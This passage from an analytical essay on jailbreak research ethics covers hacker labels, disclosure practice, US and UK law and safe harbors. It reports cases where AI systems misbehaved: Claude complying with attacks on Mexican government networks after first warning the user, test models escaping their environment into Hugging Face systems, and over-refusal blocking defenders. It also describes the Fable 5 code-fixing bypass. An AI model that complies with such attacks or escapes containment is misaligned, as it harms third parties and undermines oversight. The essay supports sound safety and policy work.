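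A contractor whom the developer hired to test the model has permission and is helping to improve security, so the white-hat label fits. But the testers with the clearest permission are also among the least independent. Longpre and Appel place testers on a spectrum that runs from the developer's own staff, through contractors, to people with no contract. The developer chooses what a contractor tests and may control what the public hears about the results, so the public may have more reason to trust a tester who never asked for permission.

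A bounty participant also has permission, but only within the program's rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty didn't cover ChatGPT, for example, so a participant who tried the same prompt there would have had the same intentions but no clear permission. Khalil Shreateh's demonstration on Mark Zuckerberg's page had the same problem. In both cases the label depends on the particular attack, so the same person can be a white hat in one attack and a gray hat in another.

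An academic with a paid account has permission to use the model but usually not to attack it, which resembles the position of a gray hat. However, gray hats in computer security typically break into someone else's system, while the academic logs in to their own account and sends a message, which is the service the developer sells.

The hobbyist who posts the result on X is harder to label. Many hobbyists jailbreak models for fun, and some, like Pliny the Liberator, consider guardrails mostly futile. Someone who wants developers to give up on safeguards isn't a gray hat, because they aren't trying to improve security as the developer understands it. They aren't a black hat either, because they haven't obviously committed a crime. The labels work only if nearly everyone agrees that the system should be harder to break, as they do for a bank's website but not for all of a chatbot's refusals.

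The fifth person, who wants help making a nerve agent, comes closest to a black hat, but the hacking is the least important part of what they are doing. They would be just as dangerous if they bypassed no safeguard and got the same help from an open-weight model that somebody else had already retrained to stop refusing.

### Where permission and intent give no answer

The developer can see what each of the five typed but not why they typed it. Intent is especially hard to judge in biology bounties, because participants have to ask questions a would-be terrorist might ask. Saying that a request is for research proves little, since anyone can say it.

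Developers have some indirect evidence of intent, such as whether the person registered beforehand, what else the account has requested, and whether a report arrived afterward. This evidence favors people who know the customs of computer security. A hobbyist who makes two hundred attempts over a weekend, tells friends about the one that worked, and never contacts the developer could look much worse than a careful criminal.

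Permission is little better as a test, because usage terms deny it to almost everyone. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms for popular systems prohibited jailbreaking and other ways of getting around safeguards. Outside a contract or an official program, an academic, a hobbyist and a person seeking a weapon all lack permission, so the test is little help in deciding whom to stop.

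Permission is mostly not an issue when researchers attack a model they have downloaded. According to Lent and colleagues, security researchers expect to need consent before testing a service running on someone else's machines, but not before testing software on their own, even if the test breaks the software's license. A professor who attacks ChatGPT without permission might therefore be a gray hat, but none of the hacker labels would apply if the same professor attacked a copy of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Both attacks may pose the same risk to other people, since a jailbreak found on an open-weight model may also work on closed ones, as many of Zou and colleagues' did.

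### Ethics and disclosure in 80 papers

Lent and colleagues nevertheless think "gray hat" fairly describes much academic work on the security of language technology. They base this on a survey of 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 in the ACL Anthology, the field's main research archive. They checked whether each paper discussed ethics, considered misuse, reported coordinated disclosure and came with usable code.

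Lent and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. If a paper had no ethics section, they checthe introduction, limitations and conclusion, then searched the whole text for words containing "ethic". Only 37% of the papers mentioned that someone might misuse the work.

The researchers who discussed risk disagreed about whether there was any. Some who proposed defenses thought misuse was impossible or unlikely. Others warned that criminals might study a defense to learn how to avoid it.

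None of the 80 papers declared coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues also criticize the 36% of papers without usable code, because defenders have less time than criminals to rebuild an attack from a description. They recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication, saying so in the paper, and releasing code where appropriate. They say researchers who decide their code is too dangerous to release should explain why and consider whether to publish the paper at all.

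Lent and colleagues call these researchers gray hats because they have no mandate and aren't directly accountable to the people a security failure would hurt. Without that accountability, they have to rely on their own moral compass, as gray hats do.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Most of the papers were about open-weight models, and Lent and colleagues themselves say that researchers seldom need consent to attack software on their own machines. Like gray hats, these researchers rely on their own judgment, but most of them didn't enter anyone's system uninvited.

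Lent and colleagues also leave permission out of their remedy, which defines "white hat" research on language models as work carefully grounded in the ethical best practices of both computer security and language processing. An academic could meet that standard without the developer's approval, by planning to limit harm and warning the developer in good time. This test is better than the traditional one because other people can check most of it, but it is a test of conduct and shares little with the traditional distinction except the name.

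Readers could easily make too much of the finding that no paper declared coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", but not "jailbreak", so the sample leans toward older kinds of attack, such as planting a hidden trigger in a model's training data. Many of the targets were also old, often BERT, which Google released in 2018, or RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019. Some teams attacked small models they had trained themselves, so they had no outside developer to warn.

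The survey also relies on what papers declare, so it would count a team that emailed OpenAI but didn't mention it as not having disclosed. It leaves out papers that hadn't been through peer review, including probably the best-known jailbreak paper, published in 2023 by Zou and colleagues, who warned developers before publishing. Lent and colleagues themselves praise a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and published after the company had responded.

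Still, Lent and colleagues estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the security papers at the field's main venues. Even papers that attacked OpenAI's models didn't say whether anyone had told OpenAI. The survey is good evidence that these venues hadn't made disclosure statements routine by 2024, but weak evidence about how often people who jailbreak current models warn the developer.

One obstacle is that reviewers in this field like attacks to be tested on many models. Software can run those tests overnight, but researchers have to contact each developer themselves.

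### What an ethics statement is worth

Researchers who use language models to hack other systems seem more willing to discuss ethics. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed 15 experimental tools and found some mention of ethics for 13 of them. The comparison with Lent and colleagues is rough because these researchers were using models to attack computers, which looks more obviously dangerous.

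The statements varied in quality. The most common argument for publishing, made in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare. Another was that the tool wasn't yet good enough to be dangerous, though this sometimes fit poorly with the results. One team reported that its tool had fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks and partly succeeded in nine, then argued in the ethics section that the tool's small set of attack methods limited the harm it could do. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

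Happe and Cito also describe a team that tried its tool on about 50 real websites, found one flaw and couldn't reach the site's creator to report it. They ask how the team had obtained approval for the test. Readers can't answer that from an ethics statement that doesn't discuss approval.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), an independent researcher, used an automated attacker against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and jailbroke them in 4 of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley is unusually open about not warning the developers, explaining that the work had identified no new technical vulnerability and that the general approaches that succeeded were already in the literature. The paper leaves out the exact prompts, but other researchers can request them.

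The explanation is partly reasonable, since developers already know that models have this kind of weakness, and Rando would presumably agree that another example teaches them little. But Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts because they might give attackers practical help, and the same prompts would probably help the three developers as test cases. The paper calls this withholding "responsible disclosure", a term that in software meant telling the maker. Emailing the three developers would have taken little effort, even if none of them answered.

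### Usage terms and account bans

For most people who jailbreak a closed model without permission, the most likely penalty is losing their account. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, had documented what looked like visual plagiarism in Midjourney's images. The company repeatedly suspended Southen's accounts without warning or a refund, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

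A ban may deter an academic more than a criminal. The criminal can switch to another model, but an academic who studies Claude needs access to Claude, often for other projects as well. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers respond by choosing milder attacks, delaying publication or sharing their findings only with close contacts. Others work on Llama because they can run it without an account that Meta could close.

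The evidence for these effects is mostly informal, drawn from the authors' own experience and conversations with colleagues. They withhold the details of most suspensions to protect people's identities. They also note that their sample excludes anyone too frightened to do the research, so it may understate the deterrent effect. However, they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The rules probably scared off more people than OpenAI caught breaking them, which is a poor outcome if the most conscientious researchers were the ones scared off.

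### Computer-crime law

Breaking a company's terms isn't automatically a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. It allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a database for a license plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose.

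That reasoning should help someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account, since they are allowed to use the service but are using it for a purpose the developer prohibits. A developer could reply that the safeguards put certain answers off limits, much as a password protects a folder. Longpre and colleagues consider it complicated to apply the law to attacks on AI models, and they mention one sign that developers may be willing to make accusations of hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have claims dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its products to obtain evidence. OpenAI made that argument in its own defense, and it doesn't show that the company would sue a safety researcher.

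Under a US Justice Department policy in place since 2022, prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety. These conditions are easier for a prosecutor to check than the hat labels because they cover how the researcher did the work and used the results.

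Lent and colleagues point out that the policy is a guideline for prosecutors and doesn't change the law, so some research may remain illegal even though nobody prosecutes it. The department can also revise the guideline, and companies can still sue.

Because the policy focuses on security, people who study jailbreaks may find it harder to claim protection as security researchers if the skeptics are right that most jailbreaks aren't security vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic language may fall outside the existing protections for this reason. A researcher who jailbreaks a model to expose racist answers could have less protection than one who gets it to write malicious software.

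British law raises a similar question about permission. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized, which depends on whether the person in charge has consented to that kind of access. A subscriber clearly has consent to chat with a model. A prosecutor could use the developer's terms to argue that this consent doesn't extend to defeating the model's safeguards, while the subscriber could answer that the access was the same whatever the message said. The act as originally passed contained no defense for good-faith research, so a good motive alone would not have made unauthorized access lawful.

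### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Existing exemptions let people jailbreak their own phones, smart televisions and voice assistants, and permit good-faith security research.

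In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to study harmful or undesirable outputs from generative AI, such as biased or sexually explicit material. The final rule, published on govinfo, records objections that the proposal was premature and so broad that it might cover Blu-ray players. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers. It thought section 1201 didn't cover most of their proposed research, but that some prompts might violate it.

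The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption because it found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, and the Librarian agreed. An exemption from section 1201 wouldn't oblige OpenAI to restore anyone's account. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

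Some of the people who had asked for protection were fairly pleased. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that the Copyright Office did not think someone violates section 1201 merely by using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests. A researcher threatened with a lawsuit under section 1201 could cite this. But the center had an interest in presenting the result as a partial win, and it acknowledges that researchers got no safe harbor and may still face claims under other hacking laws.

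The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The exemption for security research is therefore likely to continue until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026, to submit their first evidence, though even a successful petition would not stop developers from banning people.

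### Safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers protect researchers with two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would agree not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any usage terms that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, let researchers appeal penalties, and restore accounts suspended by mistake.

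In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid disrupting the service or looking at other people's data. The protection would depend on what the person did rather than their job, so in principle a hobbyist could qualify as easily as a professor.

Some developers already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider that right the most important thing to change, because a promise means little if the company can later decide that it doesn't apply. Longpre and Appel later suggested a default in the researcher's favor, under which a developer would take no legal action without evidence that the researcher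 broke its rules.

An honest developer would give up little by making the legal promise, because a criminal couldn't meet the conditions and the developer could take its time examining the person's conduct before deciding whether to sue. But the promise would protect researchers only from the company that made it. Prosecutors could still bring charges, and some material, such as certain sexual images, may be illegal to generate whatever the purpose.

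Protecting accounts is harder, because a developer may have to act before it knows who the person is. If someone is extracting instructions for a pathogen, the developer can't wait 90 days for a report. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. This would work well for the academic with a paid account but less well for hobbyists, because universities have little reason to vouch for them. The best available remedy for hobbyists is probably an appeal after a suspension, though it's reasonable to require approval before they test models on dangerous biology.

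After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI adopted part of the plan by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. OpenAI's biology bounties and Anthropic's open program for cyber jailbreaks have since given more people permission to attack particular models. These programs help people whose work fits the developer's priorities, but not someone who wants to test for racial bias or for a failure the developer would prefer not to discuss.

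None of the ten state measures on advanced AI reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) contains a safe harbor for good-faith security research that uses an advanced model. The measures came from seven states, and four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and none creates an offense for researchers.

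Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for hackers, focuses mainly on people who use a model to test other systems. It expects developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks to refuse more requests that look like hacking, including legitimate ones, though it calls this an inference. The same pressure could make developers quicker to suspend people who test the model itself, since jailbreak attempts look suspicious in a log whoever makes them.

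Disclose.io recommends the wording of Connecticut's law to other states. The law defines a cyberattack as access that lacks or exceeds authorization and that damages data or disrupts a system, so an authorized test doesn't count as one. This definition helps a contractor with a signed agreement, but an academic whose only agreement with the developer is usage terms that forbid the test would still have to argue about what "authorization" means.

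## Who bears the harms of jailbreak research

Under hacking laws, the legality of an attack depends mostly on whether the person in charge of the system permitted it. This makes sense for ordinary software, because an attack usually harms the system's owner or users. But a jailbreak mostly endangers people who have never used the model, and the developer can't give permission on their behalf.

### Victims outside the system

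A jailbreak can harm people who may never have heard of the chatbot involved. If a photo-sharing app exposes private albums, the victims are its customers. They can delete their albums, install an update or move to another app, and the company has a reason to act because it could lose them. But if someone jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients could not have protected themselves by updating the chatbot or choosing a different one. The developer loses some reputation, and the attacker may lose an account.

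Losing an account can be a small penalty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform also used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get advice on hurting themselves is both attacker and victim, and a prompt injection normally harms the model's user. But the people at greatest risk from the jailbreaks that worry developers most can't install a fix, haven't consented to the research, and have no say in when or how anyone discloses it.

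A software company that negotiates an embargo has to answer to the customers whom the flaw exposes. With a jailbreak, neither the developer nor the researcher bears much of the risk. The developer wants to protect its reputation and the researcher may want credit, so they could agree on a disclosure date that suits them both but is wrong for everyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would notify governments as well as developers, which is probably the closest the public would come to having a representative.

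### Documented harm

Criminals have already harmed many people with the help of language models, though not always by jailbreaking them. Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 includes a set of cases involving suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion. They stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers, then posted it on a public website to press the company for a ransom. The people whose card details they stole had no reason to know that Claude was involved.

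The clearest link between a jailbreak and a large theft comes from a case in Mexico. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* reports that a hacker took 150GB of government data, including taxpayer records, over about a month. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report that Claude first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. These claims come from Gambit Security, a startup with an interest in publicizing such attacks, but Anthropic investigated them and banned the accounts involved.

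In other cases the attackers hardly needed a jailbreak. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, so nothing in a single conversation revealed the deception. Some victims told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character.

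Another attacker, a French-speaking activist, spent a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model through a customer's account. The activist copied about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Key theft also harms the customers who own the keys, who pay for the computing and appear to be the source of the attacks.

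*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by security researchers at Cisco Talos, analyzes prompt logs and other files that hackers accidentally left exposed online. The hackers used no sophisticated techniques to get around safeguards, and a simple pretext was often enough. When one person's model refused, they switched to an uncensored one.

The attackers' results depended heavily on their skill. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a hacker, probably a novice or intermediate programmer, who scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 of them. Another user, who understood little about programming, wanted to flood websites with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android televisions that apparently belonged to other people. The model supplied a basic tool before it began to object. After that, the user had to keep persuading it to fix the tool's faults.

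These cases are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of harm from jailbreak research, because someone who can get a model's help by telling a simple lie doesn't need a researcher's prompt. On this evidence, researchers who publish jailbreaks have probably contributed little to recent cybercrime, and researchers who get developers to strengthen safeguards may have prevented some of it.

That conclusion may not hold for the best-protected models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. If simple pretexts stop working, criminals will have more use for a jailbreak that an expert spent a week developing. The evidence is also incomplete, because Cisco's logs came from people who carelessly left them exposed and Anthropic could report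 only the operations it had detected.

### Attempts and disputed effects

Developers' reports also include many attempts whose effects on victims are unknown or apparently small. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that tried to develop malware to steal passwords and control computers remotely. The report is good evidence of what the groups wanted, but it doesn't identify any victims.

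According to Anthropic, members of a cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding their purpose from the model. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

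The report's biology cases are even harder to classify. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to the company's weakest models, which mainly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design. The same experiments could help scientists recognize a dangerous strain in nature or help someone create one. Anthropic says it isn't claiming that the scientists intended harm, and it doesn't consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat.

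These reports come from developers, who are partly advertising their vigilance by publishing them and who alone have the full logs. But Anthropic's report doesn't read as advertising alone, because it includes some embarrassing details, such as a surveillance case in which Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

The most serious claims concern Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Former members said foreign operatives had brought laptops to the group's camps and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session reportedly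 drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both main factions then set up units to query the models, manage accounts and pass answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves.

One former member said AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful, and another said it had taught them to attack with smaller units. If these accounts are right, attacks aided by jailbroken models may already have harmed people in Nigeria. But Juelich didn't measure how much AI had improved the group's capabilities, or claim that it had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A fighter who sees a larger explosion after consulting a chatbot can't be sure the advice caused it. The study also didn't test whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards.

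CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* is more skeptical about AI's effects on terrorism in general. It predicts they will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and quotes a warning that worst-case speculation often shapes claims about terrorists' use of AI. Juelich's findings are compatible with this view, because a group with slightly better bombs and attack plans may kill more people even if AI doesn't revolutionize terrorism.

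It would help to know where the foreign trainers learned to jailbreak models. If they copied prompts that hobbyists had posted, open publication has already contributed to the danger, but if they worked out the methods themselves, secrecy among researchers would have made little difference. In either case, one expert testing a model for a few hours on one account is a poor simulation of a group whose members share methods, get coaching and switch accounts when a developer blocks them.

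### The people who do the testing

Red-teamers face a different kind of harm because they have to write the dangerous requests and read the answers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) calls this work "interactional labor". A red-teamer pretends to be a malicious person, anticipates what could go wrong, records the harmful output and then starts again. To test for racist answers, for example, a red-teamer has to think like a racist and coax the model into agreeing. Content moderators, by comparison, mostly review what other people have written.

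*When Testing AI Tests Us* cites research by Zhang and others (2024) on the possible effects on red-teamers, which include poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and moral injury (the distress people feel after acting against their own values). The paper argues for better protection but doesn't survey red-teamers, so it doesn't establish how common these problems are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) says that far too little is known about the work. It calls on computer scientists and social scientists to study the work's effects and the terms on which people do it, with the aim of avoiding the mistakes companies made with content moderation.

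How much red-teaming harms the people who do it probably depends a lot on the terms of their work. Hobbyists can stop when they no longer enjoy attacking models, but a contractor whose job is to elicit descriptions of child abuse all week has much less freedom to stop. Automation may help less than it seems to, because even when software writes the requests, a person may still have to read the worst answers to judge whether they are accurate or illegal.

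Employers can help reduce these harms, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* draws ideas from other professions that make similar demands, such as acting. Developers should also check their secrecy agreements, because an agreement that covers every answer a model gives could leave a red-teamer unsure whether they may describe a distressing session to a therapist. Adding an explicit exception for these conversations would have almost no downside for the developer.

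Red-teamers can agree to the work, ask for better conditions or quit. This makes the harm to them easier to justify than the harm to a stranger, provided their employer tells them what the job involves and they can refuse a topic without losing their income.

### Speakers of less-resourced languages

Safeguards may be less reliable in languages for which developers have little training data, and researchers often don't check. Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 security papers and found that 97% tested English and most tested no other language. Only one paper included a language they considered truly low-resource, Tibetan. Their search didn't target jailbreaks, so the share that tests English could be different in jailbreak research.

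When a model worked badly in a language, the harm used to fall mainly on that language's speakers, who had worse tools than everyone else. Lent and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that attackers can use such languages to get around a model's safeguards. An attacker in another country could exploit this weakness to get help with a weapon or a fraud, so the safeguards protect everyone only as well as they work in the language where they are weakest. Developers that sell mainly to English speakers therefore have a selfish reason to test their models in other languages.

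Speakers of a language in which a model has weak safeguards are more exposed to harmful answers. If the developer responds to a jailbreak by making the model refuse more requests in that language, these speakers also get a less useful model, although few of them had anything to do with the attack.

Researchers also disagree about whether they need permission from the speakers of the languages they use. Security researchers rarely seek consent to test software on their own machines, but people who build language technology for small or marginalized communities increasingly think they should consult those communities first. Lent and colleagues worry that using a language only to break a model may reduce it to a tool for experiments and alienate its speakers. They also recognize that waiting for consent could leave those speakers unprotected.

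A reasonable compromise would let researchers immediately report a dangerous weakness, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb in a particular language, without asking that language's community for permission. The researchers would then involve speakers of the language in what follows. Speakers can tell the developer whether its fix blocks normal conversation, which an English-speaking safety team would struggle to judge.

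### Users and defenders

Even a jailbreak report that never becomes public can harm people with legitimate requests, because developers often respond by tightening safeguards. For example, false blocks followed Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak. A false block is an annoyance for most users, but it can be much worse for someone dealing with an attack.

In July 2026, a test of OpenAI models harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and wasn't taking part in the test. According to Cisco Talos, the test was approved and the models' safeguards were deliberately relaxed for it, but the models escaped its closed environment and broke into working systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the evidence with leading commercial models. Safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked their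 requests because the evidence contained large amounts of real attack code, so the staff had to switch to an open alternative.

Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this problem a "safety penalty" and argues that it gives attackers the advantage, since they can use models without restrictions. Cisco sells security products, and one incident doesn't show how often defenders run into the problem. But it would plausibly recur, because the same malicious commands appear in an attacker's plans and in the victim's logs, and a classifier that looks for those commands will tend to flag both.

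A model that takes people's word for their intentions has the opposite problem, because criminals can lie to it, as some did in Cisco's logs. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged that models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Anthropic similarly thinks that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical biology work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

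Such programs would help established laboratories and security companies more than students, independent researchers or small hospitals. A hospital may not think to apply until someone has broken into its network. Approval also doesn't prove good intentions. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. Developers could reduce these problems by offering quick emergency access to organizations under attack and by checking what approved users do afterward.

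### Weighing the harms of testing and not testing

The Menlo Report, Bailey and others' 2012 guide to ethical computer research, offers a way to compare these harms. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest.

Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, and it extends to people affected by the research as well as its subjects. Jailbreak researchers can't get consent from everyone a terrorist might attack, but they can limit the risk to those people and consult someone whose job is to protect them. Lent and colleagues describe a good precedent from a 2023 study that scanned Ukrainian infrastructure during the war. The researchers avoided interrupting web traffic, let people opt out, and worked with a nongovernmental organization to warn the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. Potential victims of a jailbreak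 can't opt out, so warning a capable authority is more important.

Beneficence means weighing the likely benefits of research against the likely harms, and then reducing the harms. Lent and colleagues emphasize that researchers also have to consider what happens if they don't do the study. With jailbreaks, the same people outside the research are at risk whether or not the study is done. If nobody tests a model, a developer may release it with safeguards that criminals can bypass. If a researcher publishes a working prompt for a well-protected model, criminals may use it.

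There is a strong case for testing in private and reporting the results to the developer, because this poses little danger to outsiders as long as the researcher keeps the outputs secure. Publishing the jailbreak prompt needs a separate justification. Testing an agent that can act on other people's computers requires more care than testing a chatbot in conversation, as Hugging Face's experience showed.

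Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who carries the burdens. A testing program fails this standard if it protects English speakers but leaves Tibetan speakers with weaker safeguards, even if it lowers the total number of successful attacks. It also fails if it leaves contractors to deal with psychological harm on their own while the developer advertises the results.

The principle of respect for law and public interest includes being open about methods and accountable for their consequences. Jailbreak researchers may have to withhold the method, but they can still say that a serious jailbreak exists and whether the developer has responded. The legal half of the principle is hard to apply because strictly obeying developers' usage terms would rule out much of the testing the public needs.

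Kohno and others (2023) devised a dilemma, which Lent and colleagues retell, about how much to tell the public. Researchers find a security flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the device. Announcing the flaw would respect the patients' right to know about the risk, but staying silent would spare them fear about something that can't be fixed. Kohno and others show that different moral theories can justify either decision.

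Someone who might be killed with the help of a jailbroken model is in a similar position. But a patient who hears about the flaw could ask a doctor about removing the device, while someone who hears about a weapons jailbreak has no comparable choice, so their individual right to know is a weaker reason for disclosure. They can still act together to press for better safeguards or laws requiring them, and hospitals and governments can prepare for attacks. None of them needs the prompt to do this. The developer of a closed model also still exists and can usually do something about the jailbreak, so the researchers can warn it first and tell the public afterward.

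## How severe is a jailbreak, and can it be fixed?

A developer warned about a jailbreak has to judge how dangerous it is and how much of it engineers can block. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about both, and as a result all users of one of the most capable public models lost access to it for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, for defensive work in a program called Project Glasswing.

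Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House by phone. Kahn couldn't establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so we don't know whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government.

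Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat it didn't describe. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred every foreign national from using the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody that night. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

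The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26 and had lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

### The dispute over Amazon's report

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and former AI czar, gave the administration's side on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his post. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly and would lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. He considers any bypass that lets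 people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and found that other public models could do the same work without a bypass. It warned that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

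Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research at Anthropic's request. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and says the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense.

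While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS treated the jailbreak's severity as unresolved. It mostly blamed the lack of an established way for the government to assess such a report. It argued that jailbreaks are inevitable, so officials need to know how much risk a particular one poses before deciding what to do.

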